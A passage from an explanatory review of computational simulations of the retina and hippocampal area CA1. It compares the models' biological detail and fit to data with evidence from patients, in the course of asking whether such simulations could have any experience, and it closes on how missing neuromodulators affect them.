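Macular (Cessac, Demairy and colleagues, 2025) is a newer platform that contains Virtual Retina. Users without programming skills can enter equations for cells and synapses, arrange the cells in layers, play a film and watch each cell's voltage or firing rate. The size and accuracy of the simulation depend on what the user builds. The platform handles only greyscale input, treats every neuron as a point neuron and is not currently suited to simulating noise. One example passes the ganglion cells' firing rates to a model of V1 without simulating the thalamus between them. Cessac and colleagues say that no simulation can yet reproduce the behaviour of a complete retina, and that they did not design Macular to do so.

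ISETBio simulates the first stages of human vision. Unlike Macular, it includes the optics of the eye, the responses of the cones (the photoreceptors for daylight and colour) and the small eye movements that continue while a person looks steadily at something. In 2026, *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell* added midget cells across the retina, including their responses to colour.

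### Cells with branches

RetSim builds compartment models of retinal cells and circuits. It runs on NeuronC, a simulator by Robert Smith of the University of Pennsylvania that handles circuits of 1 to 10,000 neurons, according to ModelDB's *Simulation Environment*. A user can apply light or current to the model and read the voltage at any point in a cell, much as in a laboratory experiment.

This detail matters for starburst amacrine cells, whose branches respond more strongly to movement from the cell body towards the tip than to movement the other way. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which Smith co-authored, models one such cell from a macaque. It compares two explanations, one based on how signals add up as they spread along a branch and the other on differences in the timing of the cell's inputs. Researchers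 usually judge such a model by whether it reproduces an effect like this, not by how well it predicts responses to new images.

Jaxley is a simulator that can train compartment models much as engineers train artificial neural networks. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) used it to model one type of mouse ganglion cell. Their model has a filter for the photoreceptors, point neurons for the bipolar cells, and a single ganglion cell with its full branching shape and six kinds of ion channel. It has no horizontal or amacrine cells. Its input is a checkerboard of random light and dark squares, and its output is the calcium signal in each branch.

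Deistler and colleagues trained 287 synaptic strengths and 320 properties of the ganglion cell on 15,000 pairs of images and recordings. On new images, the correlation between predicted and recorded signals averaged 0.25, with a maximum of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. The model reproduced how a signal in one branch of this cell tends to stay there. It also predicted new responses better than a simple artificial network did when there was little training data, because the cell's anatomy limited the ways the model could go wrong.

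Models of larger patches tend to have simpler cells. *Retinal ganglion cells undergo cell type—specific functional changes in a computational model* (2023) describes a model of a patch 300 micrometres square, with 4,149 cones, 1,442 ganglion cells and 5,547 cells in between, but none of the cells has dendrites. *Virtual Human Retina* (Ly, 2025) describes a simulation of more than 10,000 neurons from all five retinal classes, but with only two kinds of ganglion cell, midget and parasol. The simulation reproduced many observations from human and primate retinas, and its main purpose is to test how implants would stimulate a diseased retina.

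### Networks fitted to recordings

The most accurate predictions come from artificial neural networks that include far less biological detail. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, showed images to salamander retinas, recorded the ganglion cells, and trained a network with about 150,000 parameters to predict their firing. The network passes the last 400 milliseconds of film through two layers of filters and cut-offs, and a final layer gives the expected firing rate of each recorded cell.

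No model can predict a ganglion cell's responses perfectly, because they vary slightly each time the retina is shown the same film. The network came close to this limit for both natural scenes and random patterns, and it clearly outperformed linear-nonlinear models. But a living retina takes seconds or tens of seconds to adjust to some changes in its input, and a network that receives only 400 milliseconds of film at a time cannot reproduce this. When McIntosh and colleagues added a recurrent layer with a ten-second memory, the network adapted to a change in contrast over a few seconds, but its predictions for natural scenes did not improve.

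In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues asked whether such a network works like a retina internally. They trained a smaller version, with eight kinds of unit in each of its first two layers, on ganglion cells' responses to about 50 minutes of natural images that jittered as if from small eye movements. They then compared its inner units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells recorded in other retinas. A recorded cell's best match in the network was about as close as its best match among the other recorded cells, even though the network had learned only from ganglion cells.

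The network also reproduced effects that were not part of its training. For example, when a flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells fire strongly at the moment it was due, and the network's simulated cells did too.

This effect also shows that a network can reproduce a retinal response without revealing the mechanism behind it. Virgili and Marre describe how researchers examined a deep network that reproduced the effect and suggested that the response came from bipolar cells with different timing. Researchers later found that the key component was an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, such a network may be an excellent simulation without being an emulation.

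Its accuracy may also be limited to the kinds of image it was trained on. McIntosh and colleagues found that their networks generalized better to a new kind of image than simpler models did. In primates, though, neither type of model generalized well. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation* reports that no model trained on natural films accurately predicted responses to random patterns, or vice versa.

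The network in *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) predicts the activity of 17,272 units recorded from the ends of retinal axons in mouse brains. It takes the animals' behaviour as an extra input and corrects for their eye movements. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) started from natural films rather than recordings. They trained a network of spiking neurons to predict the films about 100 milliseconds ahead while using little energy. The network developed centre-and-surround responses and the reaction to a missing flash, and it also predicted the responses of real ganglion cells.

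### What most of the models omit

A living retina works in both starlight and sunlight because its photoreceptors change their sensitivity enormously. Most of the models assume a narrow range of brightness, but Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024) added biological adaptation to a fitted network in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation*.

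Simulations of the retina also commonly omit neuromodulators. In bright light, certain amacrine cells release dopamine, which changes the electrical junctions between retinal cells and therefore how far signals spread sideways. The only transmitters in Ly's model are glutamate, GABA and glycine.

Many of the models also lack eye movements. *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* reconstructed images from the spikes of primate ganglion cells and found that small eye movements made the information in those spikes more precise. None of the models contains all 40 or so types of ganglion cell. The fitted networks include only the cells that happened to be near an electrode, so they are likely to miss the rarer types.

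### The living retina in a dish

Future models could fill these gaps. A perfect simulation would respond to any film with the same spikes as a particular retina and would produce them through the same cells and connections. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, people should treat it as they would treat that retina if it were removed from the eye.

To study an isolated retina, physiologists remove the tissue from an animal, lay it on a grid of electrodes and project images onto it. For example, *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) used 198 parasol cells from isolated macaque retinas on grids of 512 electrodes. Meister notes that an isolated retina keeps most of its function.

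This makes the comparison closer than it is for cortex, which loses most of its usual input when isolated. The retina's main input is light, which can come from a projector in the dish or a film in a program. The retina also receives very few signals from the brain, so cutting the optic nerve removes little that it needs. It does have recurrent connections of its own, since amacrine cells inhibit the bipolar cells that excite them and horizontal cells feed back onto photoreceptors. These connections survive in the dish, and a perfect simulation would copy them.

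An isolated retina cannot report whether it feels anything, so the evidence has to come from people.

### Vision without a retina

In cortical blindness, damage to the visual cortex destroys sight while the eyes remain healthy. The person's pupils typically still shrink in bright light, which shows that the retina is detecting light and sending signals to the brainstem, but the person usually reports seeing nothing in the affected part of the visual field. Some people with damage to V1 can point to a moving spot that they say they cannot see, an ability called blindsight. Researchers disagree about whether these people have some faint visual experience, but either way, a working retina is not sufficient for ordinary sight.

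However, what people say about their vision does not always match what their visual system is doing. *Hallucinations in an Elderly Patient with Severe Visual Impairment* describes Anton–Babinski syndrome, in which people with cortical blindness deny that they are blind and invent descriptions of what is in front of them. One explanation is that the speech areas no longer receive input from the damaged visual areas and produce a description without it. These cases do not show that the retina is sufficient for sight, because the descriptions do not match the scene.

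Visual experience can also occur without matching signals from the eye. People who have lost much of their sight to eye disease sometimes see vivid faces, animals or patterns that they know are not real, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome associated with unilateral vision loss* gives the most widely accepted explanation, which is that visual areas of the brain become overexcitable when they lose their input.

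People with healthy eyes can also have visual hallucinations. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 sighted people wore blindfolds for five days. Ten of them had visual hallucinations, most within the first 24 hours. Such cases show that the content of an experience need not come from the retina. They are weaker evidence that people can have visual experiences without a retina, because a covered retina is still active and most people with Charles Bonnet syndrome have some retina left.

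People who have lost their eyes provide a stricter test. As *Phantom Eye Syndrome* explains, surgeons sometimes remove the whole eyeball to treat cancer or a painful blind eye. Some patients later report flashes or images where the eye used to be, but most of them still have a retina in the other eye. The best evidence comes from electrical stimulation of the visual cortex, which can make blind people see spots of light called phosphenes. Because the current goes directly to the brain, this can work even in people who have no eyes.

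Dreams are also evidence that the brain can produce visual experience without the eyes once it has learned to see. People who lose their sight as adults often go on dreaming in pictures for years, including some who have lost both eyes. People blind from birth generally do not seem to have such dreams, so the brain may need input from the eyes while it is learning.

Together, these cases suggest that what a person sees depends on activity in the brain beyond the retina, although the retina normally supplies much of the information. They also weaken the argument that a retina simulation might see because it can predict the responses of real ganglion cells very accurately, anticipate movement and react to a missing flash. Living retinas respond in the same ways in people with cortical blindness, apparently without giving them sight.

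### Experience that nobody could report

This evidence counts against the retina's activity being enough for a person's visual experience, but none of it can exclude the possibility that the retina has some experience of its own. A person's report comes from the parts of the brain that control speech, which have access to what happens in the retina only through the signals it sends. If the retina of someone with cortical blindness had a separate experience of light, the person would still say that everything was dark, and an isolated retina could not report anything.

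The best reply is that this is equally true of the spinal cord and the network of neurons in the gut. People single out the retina because of its role in seeing, but the patients show that seeing depends on later stages of visual processing. Without its connection to seeing, the retina is no better a candidate than other nervous tissue of similar complexity.

The retina compares, adapts and predicts, but a camera that adjusts its exposure and tracks moving objects also does this in a simple way, and few people think the camera feels anything. A theory of consciousness could still give a reason to take seriously the possibility that the retina does. Integrated information theory might, since it allows some regular grids of connected elements to be conscious.

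Without such a theory, the chance that a retina has private experiences seems low, though nobody can put a reliable number on it. The chance should be lower still for existing simulations, because they omit much of the retina. Any concern about the simulations applies more strongly to the living retinas that physiologists keep in dishes.

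## Full-scale simulations of hippocampal area CA1

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. Unlike the retina, it receives information about the world only through other parts of the brain. Mammals need it to remember events and find their way around. In rats, some of its neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. The hippocampus also plays a part in anxiety.

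Several teams have simulated CA1, a region of the hippocampus, at full scale. A simulated CA1 might seem more likely to support experience than a simulated retina, because remembering an event can feel a little like living through it again.

### The loop through the hippocampus

Signals pass through the hippocampus in a loop. The entorhinal cortex, which collects input from much of the rest of the cortex, sends axons to the dentate gyrus, which sends axons to CA3, which sends axons to CA1. The entorhinal cortex also sends axons directly to CA1 through the perforant path. CA1 sends signals back to the entorhinal cortex, partly through the neighbouring subiculum, and the entorhinal cortex passes them on to the rest of the cortex. *Gather your neurons and model together* (Diamantaki and Papoutsi, 2024) describes CA1 as the "output node" of the hippocampal circuit.

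Most of the neurons in CA3 and CA1 are pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they contact. In CA3 they make many connections with one another, and a common theory is that these connections let a fragment of a memory bring back the rest. For example, the smell of a food might reactivate the cells that were active when a rat last ate it, including those that responded to the place. *Selective inhibition in CA3* (2025) describes a simplified model of the whole loop in which memories form mainly in CA3.

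Pyramidal cells in CA1 rarely excite each other. *Interneuronal mechanisms of hippocampal theta oscillations in a full-scale model* (Bezaire, Raikov and colleagues, 2016) uses an estimate that each one contacts only 197 of the others, or about one in 1,600. Most of the recurrence within CA1 therefore runs through local inhibitory cells called interneurons. A pyramidal cell excites an interneuron, which then inhibits many pyramidal cells.

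A simulation of CA1 alone has little of the circuitry that could sustain a pattern of activity or complete one from a fragment, because much of that circuitry is in CA3. CA1 also has less recurrent excitation than a block of cortex, which matters for theories that tie consciousness to recurrence. The few recurrent connections it does have still matter, since the main rhythm in Bezaire and colleagues' model collapsed when they removed the links between pyramidal cells.

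### The rat model of 2024

The most detailed model of CA1 comes from the Blue Brain Project and laboratories in Italy, Hungary and Britain. *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* (Romani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which reproduces the curved volume of CA1 on one side of a rat's brain and fills it with 456,380 simulated neurons, each a compartment model. About 89 per cent are pyramidal cells and the rest are interneurons of 11 types.

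The team started with microscope tracings of only 43 real neurons. A program stretched the tracings and varied their branches to produce 2,592 shapes. The researchers then fitted ion channels to 154 electrical recordings and combined the results with the shapes, which gave 25,355 different model neurons in the finished network. Unlike the Allen Institute's V1 cells, these neurons have active channels in their dendrites. The variety is partly artificial, though. The axons of all the pyramidal cells were modelled on a single 3.6-millimetre axon that looked unusually complete.

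The team wired the cells by Blue Brain's usual method of placing synapses where cells come close together and then pruning them. The distances that had worked in Blue Brain's model of somatosensory cortex produced too many connections between pyramidal cells in CA1 and too few from pyramidal cells to interneurons, so the team chose new distances. This produced 821 million synapses among the CA1 cells. The equations for these synapses include short-term changes in strength. The team had the data to calibrate synaptic strength for only 14 of the model's 130 combinations of sending and receiving cell type, and used averages from similar connections for the rest.

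An isolated CA1 has little activity, so the model also needs input. In a living rat, most of this input arrives through the Schaffer collaterals, the axons of pyramidal cells in CA3. Romani and colleagues represented 267,238 of these axons. Together they make over 9 billion synapses in CA1, an average of about 20,900 on each pyramidal cell. The CA3 cells are not simulated, so the researchers decide when each axon fires, and the program delivers the spikes. About 92 per cent of the model's synapses therefore carry signals from cells that are not in the model.

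### Tests against slices

Romani and colleagues used their model to repeat an experiment in which physiologists had stimulated the Schaffer collaterals in a slice of living hippocampus and counted how many CA1 cells fired. They cut a simulated slice 0.3 millimetres thick, matched its temperature and salt concentrations to the experiment's, and picked 101 cells at random. Firing 350 of the incoming axons together made all 101 cells fire. When fewer axons fired, the number of cells that fired fell almost in proportion, as it had in the real slice.

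The physiologists had also blocked inhibition with a drug, which made the real slice respond much more abruptly. When the modellers disconnected the interneurons to imitate this, stimulating a small fraction of the axons made nearly every cell fire. At half the full input, cells kept firing for more than 50 milliseconds, at up to 200 spikes a second, whereas inhibition normally stopped them quickly.

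This is good evidence that the model has roughly the right balance between excitation and inhibition under these conditions. The match was poor when the team counted every cell in the simulated slice, and became close only after they sampled cells as the experimenters had. That correction was reasonable, but it shows how much a comparison can depend on the method of measurement. For several cell types, the number of synapses each axon makes also differs noticeably from measurements in rats.

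### A dose of acetylcholine

Most simulations described so far have no neuromodulators. The 2024 CA1 model includes one, acetylcholine, which affects memory and helps keep the cortex in a waking state. Acetylcholine reaches the living hippocampus mainly through axons from the medial septum, a small region near the middle of the brain.

Romani and colleagues began by collecting published experiments in which physiologists had bathed hippocampal tissue in acetylcholine or in one of two drugs that act on some of the same receptors, carbachol and muscarine. The modellers assumed that all three have the same effects. Some experiments reported how far a dose raised a cell's resting voltage, and others how much faster the cell fired. To combine these results, the modellers calculated the steady electric current that would produce the same change in a model cell. They then fitted a curve to 28 such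 values:

I = 0.567 · A^0.436 / (100^0.436 + A^0.436)

Here A is the concentration of acetylcholine in micromoles per litre and I is the current in nanoamps. The current rises quickly at low concentrations and more slowly at high ones, and reaches half its maximum at 100 micromoles per litre.

Acetylcholine also makes synapses less likely to release their transmitter when a spike arrives. The team fitted a second curve to 27 measurements of this effect, which can be written as

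U_A = U / (1 + (A/4.541)^0.576)

where U is the normal probability of release and U_A the probability with acetylcholine. At a concentration of about 4.5, release is half as likely as usual. The equations give these values:

| Acetylcholine (micromoles per litre) | Current into each cell (nanoamps) | Release probability, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 14% |
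| 200 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

So a higher dose makes each cell easier to excite but weakens the signals between cells. Each curve accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the data it was fitted to.

To see how these effects combine, the team applied doses from 0 to 1,000 to a cylinder of simulated CA1 with a radius of 0.3 millimetres. At doses below 50, the cells' voltages rose but their firing hardly changed. At 100 and 200, they fired more and began to fire in rhythm, at 8 to 16 cycles per second. The rhythm was strongest at 200 and weaker at 500 and 1,000.

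The most striking effects therefore need very high doses. Romani and colleagues treated concentrations from 0 to 5 as biologically plausible in their simulations of input from the medial septum, but the strongest rhythm appeared at 40 times the top of that range. They also say it is unclear whether the network's behaviour agrees with all the experiments, because the experimenters used different methods.

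The model represents some effects of acetylcholine without simulating the system that releases it. It applies the same current to every cell and weakens every synapse to the same degree, although real cells differ in their receptors. The researchers set the dose before the run, and it stays constant whatever happens in the simulated CA1. In a living rat, the amount changes as the animal wakes, explores or rests.

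### What produces theta

The best-known activity in the hippocampus is the theta rhythm, a rise and fall in voltage that repeats about 4 to 12 times a second. It is strong when a rat walks around and during REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams. Neuroscientists have studied it for more than 80 years and still disagree about its source. Romani and colleagues tried several ways of producing it in their model.

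| Input to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous release at CA1's own synapses | Irregular activity at many frequencies |
| Random spikes in the Schaffer collaterals | Irregular activity, mostly faster than theta |
| Steady current into every cell | Theta at 10–12 cycles per second, but only in bouts and with certain settings |
| Spikes from CA3 in a theta rhythm, with calcium as in a slice | Steady theta at the frequency of the input |
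| The same spikes, with calcium as in a living brain | Very little firing |
| Rhythmic inhibition of certain interneurons, with calcium as in a living brain | Strong, steady theta at the frequency of the input |

Synapses need calcium to release transmitter, and physiologists often give slices about twice as much as there is around neurons in a living brain. At the lower calcium level, with rhythmic input from CA3, the simulated pyramidal cells fired on average once every hour and a half. At the higher level they fired about once every four seconds, but nearly all cell types fired at the same point in the cycle, unlike in a living rat.

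The last method imitated the medial septum, which sends CA1 inhibitory axons as well as acetylcholine. The researchers gave all the cells a steady background current, added a little acetylcholine, and inhibited one group of fast-firing interneurons eight times a second. Whenever the inhibition eased, those interneurons fired and briefly silenced other cells. This produced the most realistic theta. Pyramidal cells and two kinds of interneuron fired at nearly the right point in the cycle, but three other kinds fired more than a quarter of a cycle too early or too late, and all the cells fired less often than in living animals.

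Both methods that produced steady theta included the rhythm in the input. The model's CA1 can follow a theta rhythm well, but it could not reliably generate one itself.

### The earlier model, where random input was enough

Bezaire and colleagues had reached the opposite result eight years earlier. Their model had 338,740 cells, also compartment models, arranged in a block of flat layers, although the real region is curved. 311,500 of the cells were pyramidal cells and the rest were interneurons of eight types. Another 454,700 artificial units represented CA3 and the entorhinal cortex and sent the model spikes at random times. Simulating four seconds of activity took about four hours on about 3,000 processors.

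The network almost immediately produced a theta rhythm of 7.8 cycles per second, although its input had no rhythm. The rhythm broke down when each artificial unit fired less than about 0.65 times a second, and it weakened and became too fast when each fired much more than 0.8 times a second.

The researchers then altered the circuit to see what the rhythm depended on. Halving the number of connections between pyramidal cells cut the strength of theta to about a sixth, and doubling the number cut theta to about a fifth. Silencing some kinds of interneuron also severely weakened theta, while silencing others made almost no difference. Giving all the interneurons the electrical properties of a single type abolished the rhythm, whichever type the researchers chose.

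The disagreement may be partly due to differences in the cells and receptors that each team included. In the 2016 model, theta depended on neurogliaform cells, a type of interneuron that inhibits its targets partly through a slow receptor called GABA_B. Removing that slow component greatly reduced the rhythm. The 2024 model has neither neurogliaform cells nor GABA_B receptors, but it includes short-term changes in synaptic strength, which the 2016 model did not.

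The model's input may also have been weaker than reported. Bezaire and colleagues argued that the input was realistic because it delivered about 37,900 spikes per theta cycle, close to their estimate of 37,750 for a living rat. But when Romani and colleagues examined example data from the 2016 model, they found that each input unit fired about 0.14 times a second instead of 0.65, which would deliver only about 8,200 spikes per cycle.

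Experiments on living tissue have not settled the matter either. Ferguson, Chatzikalymniou and Skinner (2017), in *Combining Theory, Model, and Experiment*, studied a whole hippocampus that produces theta spontaneously after being removed from the brain and kept in a dish. Romani and colleagues point to later work in which silencing the subiculum in such a preparation stopped the normal theta in CA1, so the rhythm may have come from the subiculum. Hummos and Nair (2017), in *An integrative model of the intrinsic hippocampal theta rhythm*, write that theta in living animals becomes much weaker when the hippocampus loses its input from the medial septum or entorhinal cortex. But Spera, Solinas and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic network dynamics of the hippocampal CA1 area*, found support for a local source in a new full-scale model of mouse CA1, whose excitatory cells tended to fire at intervals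 that match theta even without inhibition.

### A human CA1

In *Full-scale scaffold model of the human hippocampus CA1 area*, Gandolfi, Mapelli and colleagues (2023) mapped a much larger CA1, with 5.28 million neurons and about 40 billion connections. They called it a scaffold because it mainly gives the cells' positions and connections, and other researchers can add detailed neurons later.

The cell positions come from images of thin sections of a 65-year-old man's brain. A program found about 18 million cells in CA1, but the stain did not distinguish neurons from glia, the brain's supporting cells, so the researchers picked 5.28 million at random to treat as neurons, a number based on earlier counts. They had few data on the shapes of human cells, so they represented dendrites as cones and the axons of pyramidal cells as tubes, using mouse measurements enlarged by half. The program recorded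 a connection wherever an axon's volume overlapped a dendrite's, so the model does not reproduce the man's actual connections.

The team has run the scaffold as a network only as a short demonstration. They used point neurons with standard settings, sent a single pulse to 6,706 pyramidal cells near CA2, a small region between CA3 and CA1, and simulated 200 milliseconds. Activity spread across CA1 and then along its length. In a version with interneurons, inhibition stopped the spread along its length. The demonstration was meant to test running times and check that the circuit was intact, so it provides very little evidence about how a human CA1 behaves.

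Tartarini, Triebkorn and colleagues (2026) later used a small part of the scaffold in *Co-simulation framework combining a microscopically detailed point neuron model*. They kept 110,000 of the neurons, chosen at random, and connected them to a coarser model of the surrounding brain during an epileptic seizure. This was one neuron in 48, but it removed an even larger share of the connections than of the neurons, because a connection remained only if both its neurons were kept. Each neuron had about 39 connections on average, instead of about 7,600.

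The seizure began in the coarse model, and bursts of firing then spread through the simulated CA1. This gives little support to Sandberg's worry about seizure-like activity, because the researchers had chosen the coarse model's equations to produce a seizure, and the CA1 neurons received spikes from that model. The neurons could not influence the coarse model in return, because the team had switched off signals in that direction.

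### Larger parts of the hippocampus

Other models cover more of the loop, but with fewer or simpler cells. *A Large-Scale Anatomically and Electrophysiologically Constrained Model of Hippocampus* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulates about 250,000 neurons of 25 types, well short of full scale. Some of the network's activity depended on location, as in place cells, although the researchers had not tuned it to do so. Simulating one second takes about 20 seconds, which is fast enough to run the network for as long as an animal takes to perform an action.

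*A spatially discretized convolutional neural mass model* uses data from a detailed rat model of the entorhinal cortex, dentate gyrus and CA3. For that study, the researchers reduced the dentate gyrus and CA3 to a tenth of full size, and they do not list CA1 among the regions. *Scaled Hippocampus-inspired Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Memristive Hardware* (2026) takes its settings from a full-scale model of mouse CA3 with eight types of point neuron. None of these models simulates the whole loop with every region at full size.

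### A hippocampus with nothing to remember

The full-scale CA1 models therefore lack most of the hippocampal circuit. They don't simulate the dentate gyrus, CA3 or entorhinal cortex, and artificial spikes replace only some of the signals from these regions. The 2024 model also has no perforant path. Romani and colleagues say that realistic place cells would require this path, input patterned like that of a walking rat, and lasting changes in synaptic strength.

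Without lasting changes, the model cannot store anything. It also started with no memories. The modellers drew the strengths of its synapses at random from ranges typical of each type of connection, so they don't reflect anything that happened to a rat.

The model also has no cortex that could supply the sights and sounds of a memory. When someone recalls a birthday party, the hippocampus appears to help reactivate parts of the cortex that were active at the time, including visual and auditory areas. CA1's spikes could contribute to this because other brain regions receive them. In the simulation, as in the V1 model, the spikes reach only other simulated cells. The simulation has no body or environment either.

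Theta in a simulation is therefore not a sign that the simulation is remembering something. Bezaire and colleagues produced theta from random spikes in a network that had never stored a memory. In the brain, theta accompanies memory tasks, and neuroscientists think it helps to coordinate the storage and recall of events, but its role may be to organise the timing of signals, whatever the signals are about.

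Findings from living tissue are also a reason not to infer recollection from theta. Ferguson and colleagues observed theta in an isolated hippocampus in a dish. Bezaire and colleagues compared the timing of their simulated cells with recordings from rats that showed theta under deep anaesthesia, when they were presumably not recollecting anything.

### People without a working hippocampus

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain, along with nearby tissue, to treat his epilepsy. For the rest of his life, Molaison forgot most new events within minutes. Yet he could talk, make jokes, do crosswords and describe what was in front of him. Over several days, he got better at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising.

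A patient known as R.B. gives better evidence about CA1 than Molaison, who lost more than his hippocampus. R.B. developed lasting amnesia in his fifties after complications of heart surgery, but his other mental abilities remained largely normal. After he died, Stuart Zola-Morgan, Larry Squire and David Amaral examined his brain. They reported in 1986 that the only important damage was in CA1, along the full length of the region on both sides.

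Transient global amnesia is a temporary form of memory loss in which a person suddenly cannot retain anything new for several hours and may keep asking the same question. Brain scans often show small spots of damage in CA1. Throughout the episode the person is awake, recognises family members and is often distressed by the confusion.

A working CA1 does not seem to be necessary for waking experience, since people with hippocampal damage still see, hear, feel pain and enjoy company. The damage may alter their experience, though. Some patients find it hard to imagine a new scene in coherent detail, and severe memory loss can disrupt a person's sense of time. The musician Clive Wearing, whose amnesia followed a brain infection that damaged the hippocampus and other areas, was plainly conscious, but he wrote repeatedly in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time.

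CA1 might still be sufficient for some kind of experience, even if it is not necessary. People can live healthily after losing their left kidney, so the left kidney is not necessary for filtering the blood, but it could have done the job alone if they had lost the right one instead. Similarly, several parts of the brain might each be able to support some experience, so that losing one would leave the others working. Patients with amnesia show what the rest of the brain can do without CA1, but not whether CA1 could support experience on its own. Testing that would require studying isolated CA1 tissue, which cannot report whether it experiences anything.

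If the anaesthetised rats in those recordings were unconscious, CA1 can be active and rhythmic, with its living cells and most of its connections intact, without giving the animal any experience. As with the retina, this does not rule out a separate experience in the tissue that the animal could not access. But it removes much of the reason to suspect one in the simulations, whose activity is less like that of a living CA1 and whose synapses hold no memories.

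## What missing neuromodulators, sensory input and feedback imply

All the simulations leave out parts of a living animal's nervous system, though not always the same parts. In the table, "substitute" means that the modellers replaced the missing part with something artificial, from recorded spikes to random noise. "Plasticity" excludes synaptic changes that fade within seconds.

| Simulation | Neuro-modulators | Sensory input | Local recurrence | Feedback from other regions | Thalamic loop | Plasticity | Body |
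|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain cortex, 2015 | Absent | Substitute | Present | Substitute | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Blue Brain cortex, later model | Absent | Substitute | Present | Substitute | Absent | Absent in most runs | Absent |
| Allen Institute V1 | Absent | Substitute | Present | Substitute | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Whole mouse cortex | Absent | Substitute | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
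| Retina simulations | Absent in most | Present | Present in some | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rat CA1, 2024 | Substitute | Substitute | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Blue Brain model in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) represents a single cortical column and has about 31,000 neurons. The later model in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) has about 4.2 million. Both receive sensory input through artificial thalamic fibres. In *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, for example, the researchers simulate a whisker flick by triggering a burst of activity in some of these fibres.

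Living brains sometimes lose neuromodulators, sensory input or feedback through sleep, drugs, injury or surgery. The effects on the person or animal are the best available evidence of how much each omission from a simulation matters.

### What acetylcholine and noradrenaline do

Small groups of cells in the brainstem and at the base of the forebrain supply the cortex with noradrenaline and acetylcholine. Both are plentiful when a person is awake and scarce in deep sleep. In REM sleep, acetylcholine returns to roughly its waking level, but the cells that release noradrenaline almost stop firing.

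Acetylcholine and noradrenaline both act partly on potassium channels. In a pyramidal cell, these channels let positive charge out, which keeps the voltage low, and some of them open further after each spike. Acetylcholine closes many of them through muscarinic receptors, and noradrenaline has a similar effect through other receptors. The cell then rests a few millivolts closer to its spiking threshold. A given current also changes its voltage more, because less of the current leaks away.

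The leaky integrate-and-fire equation shows how much a missing neuromodulator can matter. A cell with a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50, a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a steady input, RI, of 18 millivolts settles at −52 and never fires. If acetylcholine raised the resting voltage by 3 millivolts and the resistance by 10 per cent, the same current would drive the voltage towards about −47, and the cell would fire after about 43 milliseconds.

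In deep sleep the potassium channels are open again. A burst of firing opens more of them, and neighbouring cells fall silent together for a few tenths of a second before firing again. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages through the scalp, shows this alternation as slow waves, about one per second. People woken from sleep dominated by slow waves are less likely to report a dream. One explanation is that the silences repeatedly interrupt any complex exchange of signals.

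People dream vividly in REM sleep with very little noradrenaline, so experience doesn't seem to require waking levels. Acetylcholine is harder to rule out as a requirement because it is plentiful in both REM sleep and waking. But in 1952 the pharmacologist Abraham Wikler gave dogs atropine, which blocks muscarinic acetylcholine receptors, and they stayed awake and active while their EEGs showed the slow waves of sleep. People who take large doses of such drugs often become delirious and hallucinate. Losing much of acetylcholine's normal effect evidently disturbs experience without always ending it.

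### Whether a fixed setting can replace a chemical

A simulation can include the effects of acetylcholine without representing the molecule itself. Acetylcholine changes quantities such as a cell's resting voltage and the chance that a synapse releases transmitter, and a modeller can set these to the values they have in a waking brain. If computational functionalism is true, omitting the molecule need not matter, provided the values are right.

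There is some evidence that adding a missing neuromodulator to a simulation can reproduce its effects in living cortex. Ramaswamy, Colangelo and Markram (2018), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits*, added measured effects of acetylcholine on cells and synapses to the Blue Brain model, without tuning it to reproduce any effect on the whole network. In preliminary simulations, acetylcholine still made the network's activity less synchronous, as it does in living cortex.

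Models with no acetylcholine may still include some of its effects. The Allen Institute tuned the synapses in its V1 model to match awake mice, which had normal neuromodulators, but based the model's cells on recordings from slices, which have lost most of their neuromodulators. The tuning may have made the synapses compensate for cells that are less excitable than they would be in a waking animal. The network's firing rates could then be right even though its cells and synapses do not have the properties they would have in a waking animal.

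A fixed setting also cannot follow changes. The level of a neuromodulator at time t can be written as

A(t) = A₀ + a(t)

where A₀ is the steady level and a(t) is the departure from it. A fixed setting copies the effect of A₀ and leaves out a(t). For example, the curve that Romani and colleagues fitted for CA1 puts the release of transmitter at 71 per cent of normal when the concentration of acetylcholine is 1 micromole per litre, and at about 49 per cent when it is 5. If the level in a rat switches between the two as the animal stops and starts running, a model with a constant 60 per cent may be right on average but is wrong at every moment.

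In living animals, changes in neuromodulator levels are often tied to events. A sudden noise makes noradrenaline-releasing cells fire briefly, and acetylcholine in the cortex rises when a mouse starts to run or gets an unexpected reward. The cortex also influences the cells that release these chemicals, so a simulation that keeps neuromodulator levels fixed leaves out this feedback.

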